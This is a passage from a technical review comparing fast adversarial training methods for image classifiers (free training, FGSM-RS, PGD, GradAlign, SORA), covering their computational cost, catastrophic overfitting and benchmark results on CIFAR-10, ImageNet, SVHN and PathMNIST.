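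The weaker part of the argument is the claim that ordinary training needs so many gradient computations. Shafahi and colleagues trained for about 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, with the same standard settings as Mądry and colleagues. One NeurIPS reviewer came close to the problem by pointing out that raising m requires no extra computation, as the paper said, only while m is smaller than the number of epochs. The reviewer also presumed that the method would not converge well in very few passes over the data, and asked for a plot.

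Suppose that Free-m needs P passes over the data to reach a given level of robustness, and that ordinary training needs E epochs to reach its usual accuracy. Free training then takes mP gradient computations per image, and it adds no cost only if

$$mP \le E$$

With P = 25 passes at m = 8, free training takes 200 gradient computations per image, which matches an ordinary schedule of E = 200 epochs. But if ordinary training needs fewer epochs, free training stays free only if P falls in proportion.

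### How many epochs ordinary training needs

E had already fallen a lot by 2019. DAWNBench, a Stanford competition that ran from 2017 to 2020, ranked entries by how quickly they trained a network to a fixed accuracy, 94% for CIFAR-10. The final winning entry took ten seconds on eight V100 processors.

*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) later reduced the training needed to reach the competition's target to 9.9 epochs. A slightly larger version of the network reached 95.01% in 15 epochs and 10.4 seconds on a single A100 GPU. Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary network had the same accuracy but took 780 minutes to train. Newer hardware and a much smaller network account for much of the difference in time, but the number of epochs also fell by a factor of about 13.

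Part of Jordan's accuracy comes from how the network is tested. The program averages the network's predictions over six slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each test image, and without this step the 95% network has 94.4% accuracy. A short schedule is also possible without all of Jordan's techniques. With well-chosen settings and few special techniques, the same kind of network reached 94% in 45 epochs. Initialising the first layer with fixed filters computed from the training images cut this to 21 epochs, and several smaller changes made the remaining reduction.

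If ordinary training takes 15 epochs, Free-8 can make fewer than two passes over the data in the same time. The method therefore takes no longer than ordinary training only when ordinary training runs for many epochs.

### Fast single-step training

Wong and colleagues made this objection in 2020. They noted that the best DAWNBench entries trained networks in minutes on CIFAR-10 and in hours on ImageNet, while free training took over ten hours on CIFAR-10 and about two days on ImageNet. As an alternative, they combined FGSM-RS, an attack that takes less compute, with the techniques that had made ordinary training fast.

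For each minibatch, FGSM-RS does the following:

```
1   δ = random noise, uniform between −ε and ε
2   g_x = ∇x L(θ, x + δ, y)
3   δ = clip(δ + 1.25ε · sign(g_x), −ε, ε)
4   g_θ = average over the minibatch of ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)
5   θ = θ − τ · g_θ
```

Lines 2 and 4 each need their own forward and backward pass, because the perturbation changes in between. Each weight update therefore takes two gradient computations, compared with one in free training. The pass in line 2 could also supply a weight gradient, and the pass in line 4 could supply an image gradient, but FGSM-RS uses neither.

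FGSM-RS makes up for this by not replaying minibatches, so one pass over the data takes two gradient computations per image, compared with eight for Free-8. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that their method is "not truly free", since each epoch takes as much computation as two ordinary ones. Shafahi and colleagues had noted in a footnote that FGSM training only doubles the computation, but they considered it ineffective against multi-step attacks.

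The history of single-step training gave readers in 2020 good reason to doubt that the resulting robustness was real, so Wong and colleagues checked it on MNIST with a method that does not depend on any attack. They trained two small networks against perturbations of up to 0.3, one with FGSM-RS and one with 40-step PGD. They then used mixed-integer linear programming to determine, for each test image, whether any perturbation of up to 0.1 could change the network's answer. The FGSM-RS network was provably correct and robust on 96.8% of the images, and the PGD network on 96.7%. Exact checks at 0.3, or on networks for larger images, would have taken too long. The result shows that training with one attack step can produce real robustness, although MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10.

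The rest of the speedup came from changes to the learning-rate schedule and numerical precision. A cyclic learning rate rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. The high rates in the middle let a network reach good accuracy in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Mixed-precision arithmetic does many of the calculations with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which saves memory and runs faster on processors that support it. Both changes take only a few lines of code.

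On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues also used progressive resizing, which trains first on large minibatches of small images and later on smaller minibatches of large ones. They trained for six epochs on images resized to 160 pixels, six at 352 pixels, and three on whole images. An epoch in the last phase took almost five times as long as one in the first. They also stopped applying weight decay to the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

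Any form of adversarial training could use these techniques, because none of them is specific to FGSM-RS. The description of Wong and colleagues' code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Fast adversarial training using FGSM*, recommends them to people who prefer PGD training, because they shorten it on CIFAR-10 from about three and a half days to just over an hour.

### Time to 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

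Wong and colleagues gave all three methods a cyclic learning rate and mixed-precision arithmetic. They trained the same 18-layer network for different numbers of epochs, three times at each length, to find the shortest schedule that reached 45% robust accuracy at 8/255, about the level earlier work had reached. The table gives the result for each method on one RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics card. The number of weight updates follows from the minibatch size of 128.

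| Training | Passes over the data | Gradient computations per image and pass | Gradient computations per image in total | Weight updates | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 15 | 2 | 30 | about 5,900 | 6.34 |
| Free-8 | 10 | 8 | 80 | about 31,300 | 17.44 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 8 | 80 | about 3,900 | 17.49 |

Training times are almost proportional to the number of gradient computations. With each method, computing one gradient for every image in the training set takes about 13 seconds in total, so FGSM-RS is faster only because it needs fewer gradient computations.

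Free-8 and PGD-7 take the same time because both make ten passes over the data, with eight gradient computations per image in each pass. Recycling the gradients gave free training eight times as many weight updates as PGD-7, but it still needed ten passes to reach the same robust accuracy.

This changes how to interpret the sevenfold saving in the 2019 comparison. A pass over the data takes as long with Free-8 as with PGD-7. Free training was faster because it made about 25 passes, while PGD-7 training made about 200. The saving disappears once PGD-7 training can also be done in ten passes.

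The learning rate probably explains why the extra updates helped so little. Wong and colleagues raised each method's maximum rate as far as they could without making the training loss diverge, reaching 0.2 for FGSM-RS and PGD-7 but only 0.04 for free training. During its eight replays, free training takes eight steps at up to 0.04, which add up to 0.32 if they all point the same way, while PGD-7 takes one step at up to 0.2. The weights may therefore move by a similar amount on each visit to a minibatch, even though free training makes eight times as many updates.

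A high learning rate may also harm free training in particular, because larger weight updates make its perturbation steps more outdated. Wong and colleagues did not test either explanation, but they concluded that free training benefits less from the cyclic schedule than the other two methods.

*Fast Is Better than Free* compares its six minutes with ten hours for free training, a ratio of about 100. When Wong and colleagues ran the original free training code on their own hardware, it took 674 minutes, which is 106 times as long as FGSM-RS. The ratio is the product of three separate differences:

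| Difference | Factor |
|---|---|
| Smaller network, mixed precision and new code | 15.1 |
| Free training for 80 epochs instead of 205 | 2.6 |
| FGSM-RS instead of Free-8 | 2.75 |

The largest factor comes mainly from lower-precision arithmetic and from replacing the Wide ResNet with an 18-layer network, which requires less computation, and not from the training method. Only the factor of 2.75 measures the advantage of FGSM-RS over free training under the same conditions.

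### What a short schedule does to free training

The 45% robust accuracy target doesn't measure clean accuracy, which the short schedule affects differently across methods. Wong and colleagues separately reported longer runs, in which FGSM-RS trained for 30 epochs, PGD-7 for 40, and Free-8 for 96, equivalent to 12 passes over the data because Free-8 replays each minibatch eight times.

| Training | Gradient computations per image | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
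|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 60 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| Free-8 | 96 | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 320 | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

Free-8 and FGSM-RS were equally robust, but Free-8 misclassified about a third more clean images and took 70% longer to train. The original Free-8 network, which was wider and trained with twice as many passes over the data, was much more accurate on clean images. Making few passes seems to be a serious handicap for free training, as the reviewer had suspected.

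Other results also suggest that free training does better with more epochs. In the experiments in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021), every method trained for 30 epochs except free training, which trained for 72 to make its results comparable. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* compares a conventional schedule of 110 epochs with a cyclic one of 30. On the shorter schedule, Free-8's clean accuracy fell from 80.38% to 75.22%, and its accuracy against 50-step PGD fell from 45.62% to 43.72%.

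In that comparison, free training took 58 minutes and FGSM-RS took 15, which suggests that the 30 epochs were 30 full passes at m = 8. If so, free training used four times as much computation as FGSM-RS and still did worse on both measures. Yet Wong and colleagues got a more robust Free-8 network from only 12 passes, using a learning rate chosen for free training, so a short schedule need not lower robust accuracy if the learning rate suits the method.

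PGD-7 gained the most from the new cyclic schedule. It reached 50.69% robust accuracy, compared with 45.80% for Mądry and colleagues' original network, although the new network was smaller and was tested against a stronger attack. Both fast methods match the original PGD network, but the new PGD-7 network is about 4.5 points more robust than either.

PGD-7 also used more than three times as much computation as Free-8 in those runs. In the only available comparison with equal computation, the two methods tie at 45% robust accuracy.

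### ImageNet: 12 hours against 52

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with FGSM-RS, using four RTX 2080 Ti cards. They also ran the public free training code on the same machine, with m = 4, the best setting for free training. They measured robust accuracy against 50-step PGD with ten random restarts, using the same perturbation budget as in training.

| Budget | Training | Gradient computations per image | Clean | Robust | Hours |
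|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 30 | 60.90 | 43.43 | 12.14 |
| 2/255 | Free-4 | 92 | 64.37 | 43.28 | 52.20 |
| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 30 | 55.45 | 30.18 | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | Free-4 | 92 | 60.42 | 31.08 | 52.20 |

FGSM-RS trains a network in less than a quarter of the time free training takes. Its robust accuracy is the same at 2/255 and 0.9 points lower at 4/255. But free training has higher clean accuracy, by 3.5 points at 2/255 and 5 points at 4/255. Wong and colleagues describe the two methods as similarly robust, which is fair, but someone who needs high clean accuracy might well prefer free training even though it takes longer.

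Numerical precision is one of several causes of the difference in time. Free training took 52.20 hours in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while FGSM-RS used mixed precision. With mixed precision, free training takes 38.76 hours, which is a quarter less but still 3.2 times as long as FGSM-RS. Wong and colleagues expected mixed precision not to reduce accuracy.

Progressive resizing explains very little of that ratio. In the first phase, computing one gradient for every image takes about 10 minutes, compared with 25 for free training. In the last phase, it takes 48 minutes, because the images are larger than those in free training. The average over the 15 epochs is 24 minutes, almost the same as for free training, because the time saved on small images roughly offsets the extra time spent on large ones.

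Nearly all of the ratio therefore comes from computing 30 gradients per image instead of 92. To test whether free training could also work with 30, Wong and colleagues ran it on the schedule they had designed for FGSM-RS, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and m = 3. They first matched that schedule's 15 ordinary epochs, which meant only five passes over the data, and robust accuracy was about 22%.

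This gave free training half as much computation as FGSM-RS, so they also doubled its schedule to 30 epochs, or ten passes. Robust accuracy rose to 27.08% with the usual step of 4/255 and to 27.81% with a step of 5/255. FGSM-RS reached 30.18% with the same amount of computation, an advantage of 2.4 to 3.1 points. Wong and colleagues list the same clean accuracies for the short and doubled runs, 49.87% and 50.48% depending on the step size. This looks like a copying error, so only the robust accuracies are safe to compare.

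The faster schedule accounts for most of the reduction in computation on ImageNet. Free training kept almost nine tenths of its robust accuracy with a third of its usual computation. The choice of attack accounts for the last two or three points of robust accuracy, and this may be an overestimate because the schedule suited FGSM-RS better.

Wong and colleagues added "a word of caution" that free training may still be compatible with the fast techniques on ImageNet, and that it might recover or exceed its original performance with more epochs. They substituted one method for the other without searching for the best settings, which would have taken too long on such a large dataset. On CIFAR-10, where they did tune the learning rate, the best maximum rate for free training was a fifth of that for FGSM-RS. If the same holds on ImageNet, the free training runs there used far too high a rate.

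*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports an experiment in which FGSM-RS and free training had similar training times, 115 and 108 hours, on a ResNet-50 at 2/255. FGSM-RS reached 67.83% clean accuracy and 45.56% accuracy against 50-step PGD, while free training reached 65.81% and 43.34%. Free training's lead in clean accuracy at 2/255 when FGSM-RS had less time was therefore probably due to its longer schedule, not to replay or gradient recycling.

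### What "fast is better than free" establishes

Wong and colleagues showed that ordinary and adversarial training both need far fewer than 200 epochs, so training as quickly as ordinary training does on the 200-epoch schedule was no longer much of an achievement. They also showed that on CIFAR-10, with a learning rate chosen for each method, FGSM-RS reaches 45% robust accuracy in just over a third of the time free training needs.

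"Fast is better than free" makes a claim about computation that has the same weakness as the one it criticises. Its abstract describes FGSM-RS as "no more costly than standard training in practice", although each update takes twice as much computation as a standard one. The comparison works because FGSM-RS needs only 15 epochs, or 30 gradient computations per image, which is in the range of a fast ordinary run. Jordan's plain baseline takes 45 epochs, with one gradient computation per image in each, but the final version takes only 9.9, about a third as many as FGSM-RS needs. Some of Jordan's techniques might speed up adversarial training too, so the extra computation robustness requires depends on how well one has optimised both kinds of training.

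The ranking also depends on the target level of robustness. At 45%, FGSM-RS is easily the fastest. If the target had been 50%, only PGD-7, the slowest method, would have reached it in the longer runs, while FGSM-RS and free training would have fallen short. Measuring the time to a fixed target favors methods that learn quickly, even if they would not improve further.

FGSM-RS relies on its short schedule for stability as well as speed, which is a harder problem for the comparison. The description of Wong and colleagues' code lists long training and fine-tuning at very small learning rates among the ways FGSM training fails. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* reports that the original setup reproduced the published robust accuracy, but that FGSM-RS collapsed when trained for 30 epochs. Wong and colleagues had trained for 30 epochs without a collapse, so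 this length may be close to the limit, where small differences in the schedule determine whether training collapses.

Someone who uses FGSM-RS therefore has to watch for catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues suggest running a five-step PGD attack on a single training minibatch at the end of each epoch and stopping if robust accuracy suddenly falls. This check adds almost nothing to the training time, but stopping early can leave the network only partly trained.

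A newer warning signal uses a gradient that FGSM-RS discards. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) extends the backward pass of the weight update by one layer to get an image gradient, much as free training does, and measures how closely it aligns with the image gradient used for the attack. In one FGSM run, the alignment began to fall about 50 minibatches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The method uses the same information to adjust the attack's step size during training. Reusing gradients can therefore be useful in single-step training, even without replaying minibatches.

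With plenty of computing time, free training can be more reliable than FGSM-RS. When Pan and Yao gave each method about half an hour on CIFAR-10, their average robust accuracies were close, but FGSM-RS varied much more from run to run. In the long ImageNet runs of *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, FGSM-RS was ahead at 2/255 but collapsed at 4/255, where free training stayed robust.

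## Later comparisons and failure at larger perturbations

Free training can also collapse when the perturbation budget is larger, because of how a network's image gradients change during catastrophic overfitting.

### What changes inside the network

A single attack step works only if the gradient at the image is a good guide to the loss some distance away. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

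$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^d$$

The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and close to 0 if the two gradients point in unrelated directions. In the FGSM run on CIFAR-10 whose accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

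FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, an alignment of 0.95 means that the two gradients have the same sign for about 90% of pixel values. At 0.05 they agree on about 52%, barely more than the 50% expected by chance, and a single step no longer finds a perturbation close to the worst one. Before the collapse it did, since the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

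Low alignment develops during training. The same kind of network had an alignment of about 0.85 before any training, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that, for very wide single-layer networks with random weights, alignment cannot start below 0.5.

They then reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters, trained at 10/255. At about the sixth epoch, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. On ordinary images its output was mostly negative, so the network's activation function set most of it to zero and blocked the gradients there. A little noise pushed nearly half of the outputs above zero, which let their gradients through and changed the gradient of the whole network. Removing this filter raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its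 level before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not trace the failure to particular filters.

Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM steps of different lengths. The network classified 91.3% of images correctly after a step of 5/255 but only 38.2% after a step of 3/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. The network has learned to classify images at about the distance the training attack moves them, but the loss is high at points between the original image and that distance. PGD takes shorter steps and finds these points easily. With a budget of 3/255, it reduced the network's accuracy to 0.2%.

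If falling alignment is part of the cause, keeping it high should prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by adding GradAlign, a penalty on low alignment, to the FGSM training loss. With a suitable penalty, none of their CIFAR-10 networks collapsed, even with perturbations of 32/255 or after 200 epochs of training at 8/255. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient.

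The penalty has been less successful elsewhere. On PathMNIST, a dataset of small medical images, Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty strengths up to 1.0, and none gave more than 8.7% accuracy against ten-step PGD. A stronger penalty might have worked, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used a strength of 2.5 on one of their datasets at the same budget.

Free training also relies on the sign of a single gradient for each step, and each step is as long as the whole perturbation budget. Later replays can correct a bad step because they compute a new gradient at the perturbed image, but each correction is another full-length step that also depends on a reliable gradient.

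### Comparison at 8/255 and 16/255

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared free training with other methods on CIFAR-10 at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, in steps of 1/255. They trained an 18-layer network five times for each method and budget. They trained the other methods for 30 epochs and Free-8 for 96, counting replays (12 passes over the data), because free training needed a longer schedule to produce comparable results.

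The table gives average accuracies in per cent for models trained without early stopping. Robust accuracy is measured against 50-step PGD with ten restarts on 1,000 test images, so differences of about a point mean little.

| Training | Gradient computations per image | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 60 | 85.16 | 0.02 | 73.76 | 0.00 |
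| FGSM-RS | 60 | 84.32 | 45.10 | 72.18 | 0.00 |
| Free-8 | 96 | 77.92 | 45.90 | 48.10 | 0.00 |
| PGD-2 | 90 | 82.15 | 48.43 | 68.65 | 9.92 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | equivalent to about 180 | 81.00 | 47.58 | 58.46 | 28.88 |
| PGD-10 | 330 | 81.88 | 50.04 | 60.28 | 33.24 |

At 8/255, free training is about as robust as FGSM-RS, but its clean accuracy is 6.4 points lower and it uses 60% more computation. PGD-2 is a more informative comparison because it uses almost the same amount of computation as free training. Its robust accuracy is 2.5 points higher than free training's, and its clean accuracy is 4.2 points higher. The 2019 ImageNet experiments did not include a comparison with a method that used similar computation.

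The lead in robust accuracy depends on how PGD-2 is set up. These runs started each attack at the clean image and took steps of half the budget. With a random start, PGD-2 reached 45.06% using the same step size, no better than free training, and 48.07% using full-budget steps. As in Wong and colleagues' runs, free training's low clean accuracy is probably partly due to its 12 passes over the data.

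For perturbation budgets up to 6/255, all the methods performed almost equally well. Plain FGSM training then started to collapse, and FGSM-RS failed from 10/255. Free training and PGD-2 stayed robust at larger budgets than plain FGSM did. By 16/255, all five free-trained networks had no robustness left, and they also had the lowest average clean accuracy in the comparison. PGD-2 averaged 9.9% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some of its networks kept a useful amount of robustness.

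De Jorge and colleagues later trained three networks per setting and also found that free training collapsed at larger perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers. This confirms the failure, but we can't tell how general it is because both groups followed Wong and colleagues' short schedule with m = 8. A longer schedule or a different replay count might change the budget at which training collapses.

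Attack step size may explain the order in which the methods fail. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, free training changes each pixel value by 16/255 per step, PGD-2 by 8/255 and PGD-10 by 3.2/255. Free training could miss a region of high loss at intermediate distances, like the one in the collapsed FGSM network, because its perturbations skip almost everything between zero and the full budget. A budget of 8/255 leaves a smaller range of distances where such a region could form. The methods also differ in the number of steps, so these results do not separate the two effects. Repeating the 16/255 runs with smaller steps in free training would test this explanation directly.

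### House numbers and constant classifiers

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also used SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Free-8 and PGD-2 each used 45 gradient computations per image. At 8/255, Free-8 averaged 43.16% robust accuracy, compared with 47.28% for PGD-2 and zero for FGSM-RS. But its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 12.3 points for robust accuracy and 28.4 for clean accuracy.

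One failed run out of five would account for these figures. A network that predicts the same digit for every image gets 18.5% on SVHN, the share of the most common digit. If one network did this and the other four performed alike, those four must have averaged about 89.6% clean and 49.3% robust accuracy to give the published means. The standard deviations would then be 28.4 and 12.3 points, exactly as reported. So free training probably failed outright in one run and was slightly more robust than PGD-2 in the others.

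At a perturbation budget of 12/255, each of the five free-trained networks became a constant classifier, giving the same answer for every image. Unlike a network that has suffered catastrophic overfitting, a constant classifier cannot recognise clean images either. Its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy because no perturbation can change its answer. Judged by robust accuracy alone, its 18.5% would beat PGD-2's average of 14.3%, even though PGD-2 had a clean accuracy of 92.7%. The researchers had raised the budget gradually over the first five epochs to prevent constant classifiers, but this was not enough for free training.

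Early stopping prevents some runs from ending in collapse. With it, free training performed about as well as the FGSM methods at large budgets, but still well below multi-step training. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, for example, FGSM-RS with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, while PGD-10 reached 30.65%. The networks saved by early stopping often had much lower clean accuracy too. On SVHN at 10/255 or above, free training still produced constant classifiers even with early stopping.

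### What small budgets on ImageNet can test

The best-known results for free training are for ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even FGSM training without a random start or replays does not collapse at these perturbation sizes on Wong and colleagues' 15-epoch schedule. De Jorge and colleagues found the same. The table gives both groups' robust accuracies for a ResNet-50 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

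| Budget | FGSM, Andriushchenko and Flammarion | FGSM-RS, Andriushchenko and Flammarion | FGSM, de Jorge and colleagues | FGSM-RS, de Jorge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 38.21 | 36.86 |
| 4/255 | 30.6 | 27.8 | 25.86 | 25.12 |
| 6/255 | 20.6 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 16.49 |

At 6/255, one group found that only FGSM-RS collapsed, after about three epochs, while the other found that only plain FGSM did. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with other random seeds because that would have taken too much computation. This budget may be close to the largest that either method can handle, where chance or small differences in the set-up determine whether training collapses.

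Training without catastrophic overfitting at 2/255 is not evidence that a method prevents it, because plain FGSM, the simplest method, also avoids it there. Free training's robustness at that size is real, but it may not come from replay. Plain FGSM came within about a point of the robust accuracy that Wong and colleagues measured for Free-4 at 2/255 and 4/255, with a third of the computation. Free-4's clean accuracy was higher by 2.7 points at 2/255 and 3.5 points at 4/255.

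However, FGSM-RS collapsed at 4/255 in the longer runs where free training stayed robust, so that budget can be a real test when training is long. In Shafahi and colleagues' results at 7/255, Free-2 collapsed and Free-4 did not, which also suggests that replaying a minibatch more than twice gives some protection against collapse.

### Longer training and a stronger PGD baseline

Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, tested free training under conditions closer to those it was designed for. They trained a Wide ResNet 34-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with m = 8 and 25 passes over the data. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. All runs used the same model of graphics card and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy again means accuracy against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

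| Dataset | Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Free-8 | 85.87 | 46.13 | 359 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-RS | 85.21 | 46.36 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 85.27 | 54.10 | 998 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repaired FGSM-RS, then PGD | 85.91 | 55.13 | 238 |
| CIFAR-100 | Free-8 | 62.11 | 25.37 | 363 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-RS | 55.71 | 27.50 | 104 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 61.92 | 26.60 | 1,014 |
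| CIFAR-100 | Repaired FGSM-RS, then PGD | 61.01 | 28.88 | 257 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Free-8 | 34.75 | 14.30 | 744 |
| Tiny ImageNet | FGSM-RS | 48.31 | 19.96 | 195 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD | 45.34 | 21.62 | 2,100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Repaired FGSM-RS, then PGD | 46.73 | 21.82 | 592 |

Free training's CIFAR-10 results are almost the same as in 2019, but the PGD baseline is stronger. In 2019 PGD-7 and Free-8 were about equally robust, whereas here PGD leads by 8 points. Li and colleagues trained PGD with early stopping and a simple stepwise learning rate, which other researchers had recently shown to improve it as much as most new algorithms did. On CIFAR-100, free training had previously led PGD in robust accuracy but here trails it by 1.2 points. Free training therefore matched the PGD results of 2019, but not those of better-tuned PGD training.

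Free training compares better with FGSM-RS on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy is 6.4 points higher and its robust accuracy 2.1 points lower, though it takes three and a half times as long. On Tiny ImageNet, it is far behind FGSM-RS on both measures. Li and colleagues used the same settings for Tiny ImageNet as for CIFAR, including m = 8. Since the best replay count on full ImageNet was 4, a smaller m might have closed part of the gap.

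They also trained 25 networks with FGSM-RS on PGD's 100-epoch schedule, and every network collapsed before the 70th epoch. When they tested networks every ten minibatches instead of once per epoch, they found that even in an apparently successful 30-epoch run, the network had lost its robustness and regained it within a few minibatches. They concluded that random starts do not prevent catastrophic overfitting but usually help the network recover from it.

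To test this, they trained with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few minibatches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images suddenly dropped. The network recovered each time, without random starts. The repaired version of FGSM-RS checks for a drop every 20 minibatches and, after finding one, trains on ten-step PGD examples for the next 20. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 46.36% to 51.01%, with a training time of 143 minutes. Using the repaired version for the first 70 epochs and PGD for the rest gave the 55.13% in the table, which is 9 points higher than free training and took two thirds of the time.

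Recovery from brief collapses might also help explain why free training works at perturbation budgets where plain FGSM fails. Its later replays resemble PGD, so every minibatch could include a few corrective updates of the kind that Li and colleagues added only when they detected a collapse. They did not look for brief collapses in free training, but they found that it performed best at the very end of its schedule, so early stopping did not help.

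### Free training as a baseline for SORA

Teymourian and colleagues made the most extensive recent comparison. Their method, SORA, uses the image gradient from each weight update to estimate how long the attack step should be for the next minibatch.

The estimate treats the loss along the attack direction as a parabola. Let g be the image gradient before a step of size α, p its signs, and g′ the image gradient after the step. The loss initially rises at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute entries of g, written ‖g‖₁. After the step, it rises at the rate p · g′. The ratio of these rates gives the step size that would reach the top of the parabola:

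$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

If r is zero, the loss has just stopped rising and the step was the right length. If r is negative, the step went past the peak and the next one should be shorter. If r is close to 1, the loss is nearly linear and a longer step would raise it further. If r is 1 or more, the parabola has no peak ahead, and SORA uses the longest step it allows.

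In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant of about 5/255, averages r over recent minibatches and caps the step at twice the budget. It then draws each pixel value's step size at random between zero and α*. At a budget of 8/255, the cap applies until the average r falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the maximum, so the adjustment rarely changed the step size. On PathMNIST, it changed the step size constantly, and removing the adjustment cut accuracy against ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%.

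Teymourian and colleagues ran free training with m = 8 and ten passes over the data, which takes 80 gradient computations per image. SORA and FGSM-RS each took 60, and PGD-2 took 90. The table shows robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Free-8 | FGSM-RS | SORA | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 42.23 | 42.48 | 43.83 | 42.30 | 46.15 |
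| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 42.10 | 14.15 | 43.97 | 42.24 | 46.46 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 44.28 | 0.00 | 44.96 | 42.69 | 47.17 |
| CIFAR-10, SENet-18 | 42.09 | 27.49 | 43.82 | 42.72 | 46.42 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 19.54 | 0.00 | 21.56 | 20.72 | 22.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 19.47 | 0.00 | 21.70 | 20.65 | 22.93 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 20.99 | 0.00 | 23.77 | 22.29 | 25.20 |
| CIFAR-100, SENet-18 | 19.30 | 5.71 | 21.76 | 20.55 | 22.40 |
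| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 31.62 | 1.03 | 35.54 | 40.84 | 50.70 |
| PathMNIST, ResNet-18 | 25.52 | 1.50 | 38.94 | 42.36 | 48.41 |
| PathMNIST, WideResNet-28 | 30.72 | 1.28 | 31.73 | 38.68 | 49.47 |
| PathMNIST, SENet-18 | 29.12 | 1.03 | 34.76 | 43.50 | 46.98 |

Free training kept its robustness in all twelve settings, while FGSM-RS lost it in at least some runs in eleven of them. This is the best evidence that free training is more stable than FGSM-RS at 8/255. N-FGSM, the noisier single-step method that had avoided collapse on CIFAR-10, averaged 2% to 19% on PathMNIST, well below free training.

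SORA was more robust than free training in every setting and used less computation. It also had higher clean accuracy, for example 79.9% against 77.5% with the first network on CIFAR-10. PGD-2 and free training were about equally robust on CIFAR-10, but PGD-2's clean accuracy was 6 to 7 points higher. On PathMNIST, free training had 8 to 17 points lower robust accuracy than PGD-2, and its clean accuracy varied by as much as 10 points between runs.

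As on ImageNet, the AutoAttack results give no sign that free training relies on misleading gradients. With the first network on CIFAR-10, the free-trained model's accuracy was 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD. The difference was 4.5 points for the model trained with PGD-10.

Teymourian and colleagues did not test free training at larger perturbations. SORA kept 27.1% accuracy against ten-step PGD at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. All five of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's free-trained networks had zero accuracy at that perturbation size.

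## Whether simultaneous updates reduce overfitting

Li and colleagues stopped PGD training early to get the most robust network from it, but free training did best at the end of its schedule. One possible reason is that free training overfits less. Cheng and colleagues argue that it does, because it updates weights and perturbations simultaneously.

### Robust overfitting

A network's robust generalisation gap is its robust accuracy on the training images minus its robust accuracy on test images, under the same attack. Long PGD training on CIFAR-10 can leave a gap of more than fifty percentage points, while an ordinary network with 95% clean accuracy on test images has a gap of at most five points on clean images.

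In robust overfitting, further training raises robust accuracy on training images but lowers it on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end. When they continued training a published ImageNet network at 4/255, its robust accuracy fell from a best of 37.3% to an average of 14.5%.

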